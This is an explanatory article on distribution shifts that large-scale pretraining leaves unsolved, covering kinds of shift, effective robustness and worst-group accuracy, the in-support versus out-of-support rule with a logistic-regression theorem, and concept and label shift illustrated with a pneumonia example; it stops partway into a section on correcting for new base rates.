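# Distribution shifts that large-scale pretraining leaves largely unsolved

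## Distribution shift, pretraining and how a remaining gap is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. A tumour detector trained on one hospital's tissue slides may be used in another hospital, where the laboratory stains tissue differently. A classifier trained on satellite images from 2010 may be used on images from 2018, when the buildings have changed. Errors usually rise after such a shift, sometimes slightly and sometimes so much that the model does no better than guessing. Models pretrained on very large collections of web data perform much better than earlier models under many of these shifts. Other shifts still cause large errors, and researchers have not settled why pretraining helps much more with some shifts than with others.

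A data distribution is how often each possible example occurs. An example is an input, x, paired with its correct answer, y, such as a photograph and the word "kettle". In one collection of kitchen photographs, electric kettles on worktops may be common and blackened pots over open fires almost absent. Developers normally test a model on examples that they held back from the same collection. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that a low error on such a test guarantees performance only on further examples from exactly that distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, counts the prompts, their format, the scoring rule and the judge as parts of the distribution that a language-model benchmark defines.

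### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Pretraining is training a model on a very large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples for that task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report, gives the example of a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Its developers pretrain it on unlabelled images from across the world, fine-tune it on labelled examples from Nigeria, and use it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. The Nigerian examples are the reference data, meaning the data for the task rather than for pretraining. The shift that matters for the task is from Nigeria to Malawi, even though the pretraining images may have included Malawi.

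In zero-shot use, the user describes the task in words and the pretrained model attempts it without fine-tuning. There are no reference data, so researchers use a standard test set as the point of comparison, and that choice affects the results.

The standard test case for zero-shot vision is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021. OpenAI's *CLIP* says the models are trained to take an image from the web and pick out the text that accompanied it from among 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. One part of the model turns images into lists of numbers and another does the same for text. Training moves the numbers for an image towards those for its own caption and away from those for the others. To classify a photograph as a dog or a cat, the user writes two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the better match. New categories require only new captions.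 The results can depend on how the captions are worded, and finding good ones sometimes takes trial and error.

### Kinds of shift

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts shifts by which part of the distribution moves.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a bird-identification app trained on sunny photographs might be used on foggy ones, where the correct label for a robin is still "robin".

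In label shift, the frequencies of the labels, p(y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. Flu produces the same cough in July as in January, but far fewer coughing patients have flu in July. Known methods can correct for label shift if the new frequencies can be estimated.

Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input. "Who is the prime minister?" is the same question before and after an election.

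Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups within the data. For example, a speech recogniser trained mostly on young speakers may be used in a care home, where most speakers are old.

Real changes usually combine these categories. A new hospital can bring different scanners, a different share of patients with cancer and a different mix of ages. The categories also don't capture whether the new inputs could have appeared in the reference data, which matters a good deal for what additional data can do.

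### What pretraining achieved by 2021, and what it seemed likely to miss

The clearest success concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that has long been the standard benchmark for recognising objects. Two further test sets show the same kinds of object in other forms, one as pencil-like sketches and the other as paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. A conventional classifier trained only on ImageNet photographs does badly on both. The table compares one such classifier, ResNet-101, with CLIP and SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same general type as CLIP. The ResNet-101 scores come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), the CLIP scores from *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023), and the SigLIP 2 scores from *VITRIX-CLIPIN*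 (2025).

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 27.6 |
| CLIP (zero-shot) | 76.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 70.2 |

(The renditions test covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which helps to explain scores above those for ordinary photographs.)

ResNet-101 and CLIP are about equally good on photographs, so general skill at recognising objects does not explain CLIP's advantage on sketches. Near copies of the test sketches in CLIP's pretraining data account for only a modest part of it. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* reports removing about 8.3 million pretraining images similar to the test sketches and retraining a smaller CLIP model, which still scored 43.2 percent on sketches, well above ResNet-101. This result does not rule out that CLIP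 does well on sketches because the web contains many sketches of other things.

Xie and colleagues reviewed such results in 2021, in the Stanford report's section on robustness. They called pretraining a particularly promising approach because it had improved accuracy under many kinds of shift, whereas most earlier remedies worked only for narrow ones. The shifts they cited included image corruptions, new topics in text, and satellite images from new places. But they expected two kinds of problem to persist.

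One was spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model learns to treat grass as evidence for "cow" and may misclassify a cow on a beach. A diverse pretraining set may supply counterexamples, but it may also have its own biases. Their main argument was that scale alone does not necessarily enable a model to identify which of the features that work on the reference data will stop working later.

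They also doubted how far pretrained models could extrapolate, especially across time, because language models of the day could not keep up with changes in facts or usage without retraining. They noted that zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images, and that ImageNet pretraining did little to improve large models on medical images. They called it a major open problem to define the types of shift for which pretraining works.

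Later results mostly support this caution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a benchmark in which all eight satellite-image models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent in performance under changes of place, sensor or period, and pretraining on satellite images did not improve robustness. For tabular data, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a gap under every kind of shift tested, though the gap was small for a geographic shift in voting data.

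### Effective robustness

The simplest measure of a gap is the drop in accuracy from the reference data to the shifted data, but it can mislead. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical models. Under a shift, one falls from 80 to 75 percent and the other from 90 to 76. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Its higher accuracy there may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

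Their answer was effective robustness, accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on unshifted data would predict. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Take many ordinary models and record two accuracies for each, r on the reference data and s on the shifted data.
2. Put both accuracies on a probit scale, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. This stretches the ends of the range, so that a step from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than a step from 50 to 51. (Taori and colleagues used the closely related logit scale.)
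3. Fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b. Converted back to ordinary accuracies, it gives the expected score β(r) = Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(r) + b).
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one: ρ = s − β(r).

If the fit gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, a model that scores 84 percent on the reference data should score about 69 percent after the shift. If it scores 75 percent instead, its effective robustness is about 6 points.

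The method depends on ordinary models falling on a line, and they often do. Miller and colleagues compared 219 models on ImageNet and on a careful replication of its test set, and the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation. Bigger networks, longer training and more data of the same kind moved models along the line, not above it. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that only training on larger and more diverse data gave robustness to several natural shifts at once, and it didn't always do so. One model trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the line.

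On other shifts, there is no clear linear relation between accuracy before and after the shift. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that spurious correlations make the relation nonlinear even on the probit scale. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that do better on the reference data do worse after the shift. Effective robustness is therefore least informative on some of the shifts that pretraining seems least likely to fix.

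A deeper objection concerns the choice of reference data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, noticed that earlier comparisons used ImageNet accuracy as the reference for CLIP-type models, which had not trained on ImageNet. This lowers the shifted accuracy expected of those models, so their actual accuracy looks better by comparison. When the reference was instead a test set drawn from the CLIP-type models' own web data, the ImageNet models looked more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both test sets together. For models trained on 15 million captioned images from LAION, a public web collection, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero.

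CLIP's accuracy on sketches is unchanged, but the gain looks like the ordinary result of training on different data, with no sign that the models generalise beyond their data better than older ones did. The correction is also limited because it requires knowing what a model was trained on, and that information is private for many large models.

### Worst-group accuracy and the difference between groups

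Effective robustness summarises average performance on a whole test set in one number, which can be high even when the model hardly works for one group. Two other measures are computed from A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ, the model's accuracies on k groups, such as regions, dialects or hospitals.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them:

W = min(A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ)

Miller and colleagues, for instance, scored satellite-image models by their accuracy in whichever region of the world came out worst. The largest difference between groups, which Richards and colleagues use to compare regions, is

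D = max |Aᵢ − Aⱼ|, taken over all pairs of groups,

or simply the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on photographs from one region and 50 percent on photographs from another, and its successor scores 80 and 62. Worst-group accuracy has risen by 12 points, but the gap between the regions has grown from 10 points to 18. Effective robustness, with the first region as the reference, may not have changed. If ordinary models that score 60 percent in the first region tend to score 50 in the second, and those that score 80 tend to score 62, then both models are on the line and ρ is zero for each.

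The newer model is the better choice for someone in the second region, but it serves the two regions less equally than the older one. A small gap isn't enough to make a model good, since one that scored 45 percent in both regions would have no gap and serve everyone worse. Richards and colleagues found a similar widening gap on one collection of household photographs, where accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa as models improved.

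### What "unsolved" means

A shift counts as unsolved here if a gap persists in the best models that researchers have tested on it. Richards and colleagues use the word this way when they call differences between regions "unsolved by today's best models". A shift can be unsolved in this sense even if more data would close the gap. In Richards and colleagues' early experiments, retraining only a model's final layer on more representative images cut the regional difference by more than two-thirds.

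Whether a shift counts as largely unsolved also depends on the date. Sketches would have fit that description far more clearly in 2020 than they do now, and a result from 2023 does not establish how well a model from 2026 would do.

A measured gap can also arise because the shifted images are harder. Some are blurred or show only part of an object, and even a perfect learner would lose accuracy on them. Taori and colleagues addressed this by choosing test sets whose labels people had checked thoroughly, and they cited evidence that humans do about equally well on ImageNet and its replication. Few shifts have such a human comparison, and without one it is hard to say how much of a gap better training could remove.

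## Shifts inside and outside the range of the training data

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike those in the reference data but does not remove biases in those data. If this is right, some errors will remain however much pretraining is added, and developers will have to change the reference data or the fine-tuning to get rid of them.

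The rule came from an uneven pattern on ImageNet. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the usual line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet photographs, then measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on the same photographs. On sketches, some pretrained models scored far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, the replication of the original test set, the best was only 1.80 points above it. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images, so a lack of scale is unlikely to explain the small gain.

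### In-support and out-of-support shifts

In an in-support shift, every new input could reasonably have come from the reference data, and only the frequencies differ. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. In the reference photographs, 90 percent of the cats are indoors and 90 percent of the dogs are outdoors. When the classifier is used, the proportions reverse. The shift is in-support because the reference data already contained a few outdoor cats and indoor dogs, but a model that treats a sofa as evidence for "cat" will still make many errors.

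In an out-of-support shift, the model receives inputs that the reference data could not reasonably have contained. For example, if all the reference photographs were taken during the day and users photograph their animals at night, the lighting is new to the model.

Label shift is usually in-support, and so are most shifts in which a spurious correlation no longer holds. A subpopulation shift is also in-support, unless one of the groups was missing from the reference data.

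### A theorem about starting weights

The theoretical support for the rule is a theorem about logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Each input x is a list of d numbers, called features, and its label y is +1 or −1. The model has one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get a score, w·x, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Training starts from initial weights w_init, which may be random or the result of pretraining. Gradient descent, a series of small downhill steps, then minimises the logistic loss over the reference data:

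L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·x)))

The theorem requires the reference inputs to lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, so that they do not vary in some directions. It also requires the loss to have a minimum. The loss has no minimum if the model can separate the two classes perfectly, because ever larger weights then keep lowering it.

The proof runs as follows:

1. The gradient of the loss is −Σ y x / (1 + e^(y(w·x))). This is a weighted sum of the reference inputs, so it lies in W.
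2. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient. The part of the initial weights at right angles to W therefore never changes.
3. That part adds nothing to the score of any reference input, so the rest of the weights move exactly as they would without it.
4. Within W, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, w*. With a suitable step size, gradient descent reaches it from any start.

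The learned weights are therefore

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W)

The reference data alone determine w*. Whatever remains of pretraining is in the other term, which affects only inputs outside W.

A small example shows both halves of the rule. Suppose the reference data are ten photographs of cats (+1) and ten of dogs (−1), all from daytime. The first feature is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. Nine of the cats are indoors and nine of the dogs are outdoors. The second feature describes how the animal's eyes shine under a flash, +1 if like a cat's and −1 if like a dog's. There is no eyeshine by day, so this feature is zero in all 20 photographs. The gradient for its weight is

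∂L/∂w₂ = −Σ y x₂ / (1 + e^(y(w·x))) = 0

because x₂ is zero in every term, and training never changes w₂. The setting agrees with the label in 18 photographs and disagrees in two, so the loss is 18 log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + 2 log(1 + e^(w₁)), which is lowest at w₁ = ln 9, or about 2.20.

A model trained from scratch starts at (0, 0), while a pretrained model starts at (0, 3). The pretrained weights are sensible because they put no weight on the setting and a positive weight on eyeshine. Fine-tuning overwrites the weight on the setting but leaves the weight on eyeshine unchanged, so the pretrained model ends at (2.20, 3), while the model trained from scratch ends at (2.20, 0).

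| New photograph | Features | Score, from scratch | Score, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors by day | (1, 0) | 2.20 (cat) | 2.20 (cat) |
| Cat outdoors by day | (−1, 0) | −2.20 (dog) | −2.20 (dog) |
| Cat outdoors at night | (−1, 1) | −2.20 (dog) | 0.80 (cat) |

No improvement in pretraining would help with the outdoor cat by day. At night, the pretrained weight of 3 corrects the error only because it is larger than the bias of 2.20. With a pretrained weight of 1, the score would be −1.20 and the error would remain. So pretraining can help with an out-of-support input, but it isn't guaranteed to.

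Pretraining can also do harm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball category, and fine-tuned on a smaller dataset without one. The model remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, while a model trained from scratch on the smaller dataset was not.

### The experiments on images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on deep networks by altering ImageNet in four ways. They trained one network from scratch on each version as a baseline, then fine-tuned two pretrained models of the same size, CLIP and AugReg.

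| Alteration | Reference images | Shifted images | Kind of shift | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tied to their category, half a random colour | All have a random colour | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 categories are rarer than the other 500 | The frequencies swap | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colour | Out-of-support | Substantial |
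| Vertical flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The comparison between the two tints is the most informative because the shifted images have the same kind of random colouring in both cases. Pretraining helped when the colour was new and did almost nothing when the colour had been a misleading clue in the reference data.

Natural shifts are harder to classify, because a set of sketches may include a few that look like photographs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore divided three test sets image by image. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from images in the shifted set, and used its probabilities to estimate how much likelier each image was under one distribution than under the other:

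p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] × [p(shift) / p(ref)]

Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support. For both sketches and artistic renditions, pretrained models had far more effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support images. This remained true after an adjustment for difficulty, measured by how many baseline models got an image wrong. The adjustment gave more weight to out-of-support images that were about as difficult as the in-support ones.

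The in-support parts are small, though, with only 162 of about 50,900 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions. With 162 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent is about 4 percentage points, although comparing models on the same images cancels some of that noise.

In the last experiment, models classified hair as blond or not blond in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, 24 percent of the women are blond but only 2 percent of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. In worst-group accuracy, a CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole collection had very little effective robustness over models trained from scratch.

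Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a tiny replacement. They took photographs of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, changing only the pixels in the hair. Age, hairstyle and everything else were then equally common in both classes, and nobody had to list the possible shortcuts in advance. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these images gave both high accuracy and much more robustness than the full collection did. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were robust too, but needed many more of them to become comparably accurate. The pretrained model also carried over better to men, whom the small set left out entirely. (Choosing the training settings took more than 64 images, since the researchers averaged results over 32 such sets drawn from a pool of 16,000.)

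This experiment supports the practical side of the rule better than the others do. If pretraining supplies the variety, the reference data can be small and narrow, and a small set is much easier to clean of biases. In a further experiment, on satellite images, pretraining and last-layer retraining on balanced data mostly corrected different errors.

### The argument step by step

The argument from the theorem to the rule has four steps:

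1. Fine-tuning settles how a model treats inputs within the range of its reference data, whatever weights it started from.
2. The starting weights affect how it treats inputs beyond that range.
3. Shifts divide, at least roughly, into those that bring inputs from within the range and those that bring inputs from beyond it.
4. Pretraining changes only the starting weights, so it can reduce only the errors on inputs from beyond the range.

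The conclusion depends on the other three claims, and each is less certain for real models than for logistic regression.

### Does fine-tuning override the starting weights?

The theorem does not carry over directly to deep networks. Taken literally, it would not even explain the results on sketches. ImageNet has over a million photographs, which probably vary in every direction that raw pixels allow. If so, a linear model trained on those pixels would have no directions left for pretraining to affect. For a deep network, the "range" of the data has to be defined in terms of the features the network has learned, and the theorem does not provide that definition.

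Even slightly more complicated models behave differently. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) analyses diagonal linear networks, which are linear in their inputs but have more than one layer. The starting weights determine which of four regimes the network is in, and these regimes differ in how far fine-tuning can reuse old features and learn new ones. Pretraining therefore influences how fine-tuning proceeds, and its effects also persist in the directions that fine-tuning does not change.

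The theorem also assumes that training reaches the minimum. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's zero-shot classifier only lightly, the model kept substantial effective robustness, even to the spurious tint. But the lightly tuned models were generally less accurate on both the reference and the shifted images, so a developer choosing by accuracy would not pick them.

The evidence for large language models is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) includes an instruction-following task in which 90 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained a spurious pattern. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 33.8, 33.4 and 31.4 percent, so the largest had no advantage. With two other training methods, scores also didn't consistently rise or fall with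 model size. However, model size is only a rough proxy for the amount of pretraining.

*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examines a different bias, a model's reliance on where something appears in the image. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced this bias slightly but also introduced some position bias from the pretraining itself.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a remedy that closely resembles the theorem. The method first identifies a factor that the fine-tuning data link spuriously to the task, then alters the gradient so that fine-tuning builds no new reliance on that factor. In the cats and dogs example, this would protect the weight on the setting, as the weight on eyeshine was already protected. The pretrained model can still use the factor where it is relevant.

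### Do the starting weights help beyond the range?

Recent medical evidence supports this half of the rule. *nnFoundation* (2026), on pretrained models for three-dimensional medical scans, reports tests of models fine-tuned on one dataset and evaluated on another with different sites, scanners, imaging protocols and patients. The models with large-scale pretraining kept more of their accuracy and had the best overall results under these shifts.

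The benefit is less clear for tabular data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* found that models pretrained on real tables tended to score higher after a shift than those pretrained on synthetic tables, but their scores did not tend to drop less.

A cleaner test would vary the pretraining data and hold everything else constant, which is too expensive for large language models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) runs this test on models trained on artificial tasks, each of which can be answered in a desired or an undesired way. Four models differed only in the proportion of undesired answers in pretraining, which ranged from 32.5 to 100 percent. All four then learned to give the desired answers, and further narrow fine-tuning taught them to give the undesired ones in a limited area. On harder-to-learn tasks, the spread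 of the undesired behaviour to other areas seemed to depend on how common it had been in pretraining. So pretraining did shape behaviour beyond the fine-tuning data, in this case for the worse.

### Can shifts be sorted into the two kinds?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that few natural shifts are purely in-support, and their method gives an odd result on ImageNet-V2. It labels 8,080 of the 10,000 images out-of-support, yet pretraining brought very little effective robustness on them. Their explanation is that these images look much like ImageNet but are harder, so the errors don't come from a failure to extrapolate. That may well be right, but it means that a classifier can detect differences between two datasets that have nothing to do with why models fail, so an out-of-support label is poor evidence that pretraining will help.

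Knowing that a shift involves a spurious correlation is also not enough to tell whether pretraining will solve it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data. Methods that improved accuracy under one type of shift tended to improve it under others, including spurious correlations and unseen attributes. This seems to contradict a rule that treats those two types differently.

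Jeon and colleagues' standard illustration of a spurious correlation is a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. This training set contains no red hearts, so the shift is out-of-support by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition. Jeon and colleagues also compared plain accuracies rather than effective robustness. Their results are therefore compatible with the rule but don't support it.

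### Rare counterexamples

The strongest evidence against a strict version of the rule comes from language. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studies models that decide whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, the first sentence usually implies the second when the second reuses its words. The test set, HANS, includes many pairs for which this shortcut fails. For instance, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists.

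A BERT language model trained from scratch scored 49.9 percent on HANS, about the same as guessing. The pretrained version scored 62.5, and RoBERTa-large, a larger model pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1.

Tu and colleagues traced the gain to a few examples in the training data. In 727 of the 393,000 sentence pairs, the first sentence contained all the words of the second but did not imply it. As the researchers removed more of these pairs, most pretrained models fell to near-random scores on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. The models also learned the rare cases late. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

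In a second task, recognising paraphrases, a few counterexamples were not enough. The training data contained 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, yet pretraining gave little or no improvement on a test set of such pairs. The test sentences were longer and more complex than those in HANS.

Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining does not enable extrapolation to unseen patterns. The eyeshine example shows how this conclusion and Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule can both be right, though they seem opposed. Without counterexamples, fine-tuning puts a large weight on shared words, and anything the model learned about grammar in pretraining may be too weak to outweigh it, just as a pretrained weight of 1 was too small to outweigh 2.20.

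The disagreement is about in-support shifts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that a shift with very few counterexamples is close to out-of-support, so pretraining can help a little by extrapolating from them. In their own experiment, pretraining brought some effective robustness when 90 percent of the reference images had the misleading tint. But the other 10 percent of ImageNet is about 120,000 images, and it is a stretch to call that very few. It seems better to treat the rule as a matter of degree. Pretraining reduces the number of examples a model needs to learn a pattern, which matters most when counterexamples are scarce but present.

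Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, fits that description. The rarest combination of bird and background has 56 of the 4,795 training images. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) included Waterbirds in SubpopBench, a benchmark for subpopulation shift, and varied the data used to pretrain a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The table gives the transformer's worst-group accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on Waterbirds, on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, and on NICO++, a set of everyday images in which some groups are missing from training.

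| Pretraining data | Size | Waterbirds (%) | CheXpert (%) | NICO++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million images | 51.2 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million images | 69.9 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| SWAG (Instagram images with hashtags) | 3.6 billion images | 82.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| LAION-2B (CLIP training) | 2.3 billion captioned images | 39.6 | 49.2 | 33.3 |

A rise of more than 31 points on Waterbirds is evidence against the idea that pretraining does nothing about biases in the reference data. The size of the pretraining dataset does not explain the rise by itself, since the CLIP model did worse than the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K despite using nearly 2,000 times as many images. The pattern also does not hold for every network. Pretraining a ResNet, an older design, on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K lowered its Waterbirds score from 76.5 to 74.5 percent.

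Yang and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy rather than effective robustness, the measure Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, so some of the gain may come from better recognition of birds in general. If so, the rule would still hold for effective robustness, even though the SWAG model is much more accurate on photographs from the rarest group.

### Models with no reference data

Zero-shot models are not fine-tuned on reference data, so they cannot pick up a bias from it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that they are often more robust than fully fine-tuned models, though typically less accurate on the reference distribution. If a zero-shot model relies on a spurious correlation, it must have learned it in pretraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) explains that the way people select and collect text can link irrelevant features of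 a prompt to the answer, and that the trained model still relies on this link when it is used.

For a pretrained model, the relevant range is that of the pretraining data. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) uses this range to define in-support and out-of-support shifts for models that work out a mathematical function from examples in the prompt. Its theoretical guarantees cover only functions within the pretraining range. In its simulations, the coefficients of the pretraining functions lie between −1 and 1, so a test with coefficients between 0.5 and 1 is in-support and one with coefficients between 1 and 2 is out-of-support.

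The distinction between shifts inside and outside the range of the training data is less clear for a model pretrained on the web. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. For instance, the many sketches on the web may account for part of CLIP's success on the sketch test. Much of what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call extrapolation may therefore involve inputs that the pretraining data cover but the reference data do not.

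This also affects one of the remedies they discuss, combining a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one. The combination can reduce errors from biased reference data because those data did not influence the zero-shot model, but it will not help if the web data contain the same bias.

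## When the right answer or the base rates change

A model can fail even when its inputs resemble its training data. The same chest X-ray may call for a different diagnosis after doctors change the definition of a disease. A shadow on the lungs is also weaker evidence of pneumonia in a month when few people have it. Training on more varied X-rays would not teach the model about either change.

### One hospital, three shifts

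Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has pneumonia (y) from whether an X-ray shows a shadow on the lungs (x). Half of the patients in its training data have pneumonia. A shadow appears in 80 percent of patients with the disease and 20 percent of those without it, so 80 percent of patients with a shadow have pneumonia.

Under covariate shift, a hospital might start to X-ray many more people with clear lungs, but a shadow on an X-ray would indicate pneumonia as often as before, so p(y|x), the probability of pneumonia given the X-ray, stays the same.

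Under label shift, pneumonia becomes rare but looks the same on an X-ray, so p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). It happens, for example, when the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia and half of the patients with a shadow who used to count as cases no longer do.

| | Patients with a shadow (%) | Pneumonia among patients with a shadow (%) | Pneumonia among all patients (%) | Shadow among patients with pneumonia (%) |
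|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Covariate shift | 10 | 80 | 26 | 31 |
| Label shift | 23 | 17 | 5 | 80 |
| Concept shift | 50 | 40 | 30 | 67 |

Label shift also changes p(y|x), here from 80 to 17 percent, so the literal definition of concept shift includes it. The practical difference is that under label shift the new base rate determines every change in p(y|x), whereas redefining the label can change the answer for some X-rays but not others.

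In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) consider label shift a reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Covariate shift is a more natural assumption when the input helps cause the label, as when a model predicts lung disease from smoking history.

### The lowest possible error under concept shift

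Suppose the same input deserves answer A in a share q of cases and answer B in the rest, and nothing in the input shows which. A predictor that always answers A is wrong in 1 − q of the cases, and one that always answers B is wrong in q. A predictor that answers A with probability r has the error rate

r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q

This is a weighted average of the other two error rates, so it cannot be lower than the smaller one, min(q, 1 − q).

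For example, a single model might read equal numbers of X-rays with a shadow from two hospitals, one that uses the old definition of pneumonia and one that uses the stricter definition. Of these patients, 80 percent count as having pneumonia at the first hospital and 40 percent at the second, so q is 0.6. If the input doesn't identify the hospital, the model's best policy is to predict pneumonia for all of them, which is wrong 40 percent of the time. A million more X-rays would give a better estimate of q but would not reduce the error.

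### Turning concept shift into covariate shift

The main reply is that developers can give the model the missing context. If the model's input includes the hospital, it can predict pneumonia for patients with a shadow at the first hospital and no pneumonia for those at the second. Its error rates are then 20 and 40 percent, or 30 percent on average instead of 40. The remaining error occurs because a shadow is weak evidence of pneumonia, and a blood test might reduce it.

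If p(y|x, c) is stable, where c is the context, a change in the mix of hospitals changes only p(x, c). This is covariate shift with (x, c) as the input. Diverse data can then help if they show how the answer depends on c. The name of a new hospital does not help a model that has never learned which definition that hospital follows.

Places and dates are often recorded. An instruction can supply the context if someone can state the rule. If nobody can, a few labelled examples can supply it instead, but someone has to label them after the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that misleading or too narrow examples in a prompt can make matters worse. None of these methods helps when nobody has recorded the relevant factor or noticed the change.

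In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on Californian census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 points in Puerto Rico. The relation between the features and income differed most between the two places among college-educated people in occupations such as management and education. The researchers suspected a language barrier, because most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency from the same census survey as a feature, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference when they applied the model to South Dakota, so which added features help depends on where the model is used. The researchers also needed labelled records from Puerto Rico to find where the relation had changed.

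A language model's general knowledge might supply some of the missing context. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, wrote census records out as text, used a language model to turn the text into lists of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. They compared this approach with methods that use the original columns, across 7,650 pairs of training and test states. Where one method won by more than a point, theirs won 85 percent of the time for predicting income but only 45 percent for predicting public health insurance.

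Fine-tuning the small network on 32 labelled records from the new state raised those shares to 86 and 56 percent. On the insurance task, the 32 records improved performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the worst shifts. So general knowledge from pretraining did not reliably replace local information, but it helped the model learn from a small number of local records.

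### Correcting for new base rates

Bayes' rule gives an exact correction for label shift. Let π be the old base rate of pneumonia and π′ the new one.

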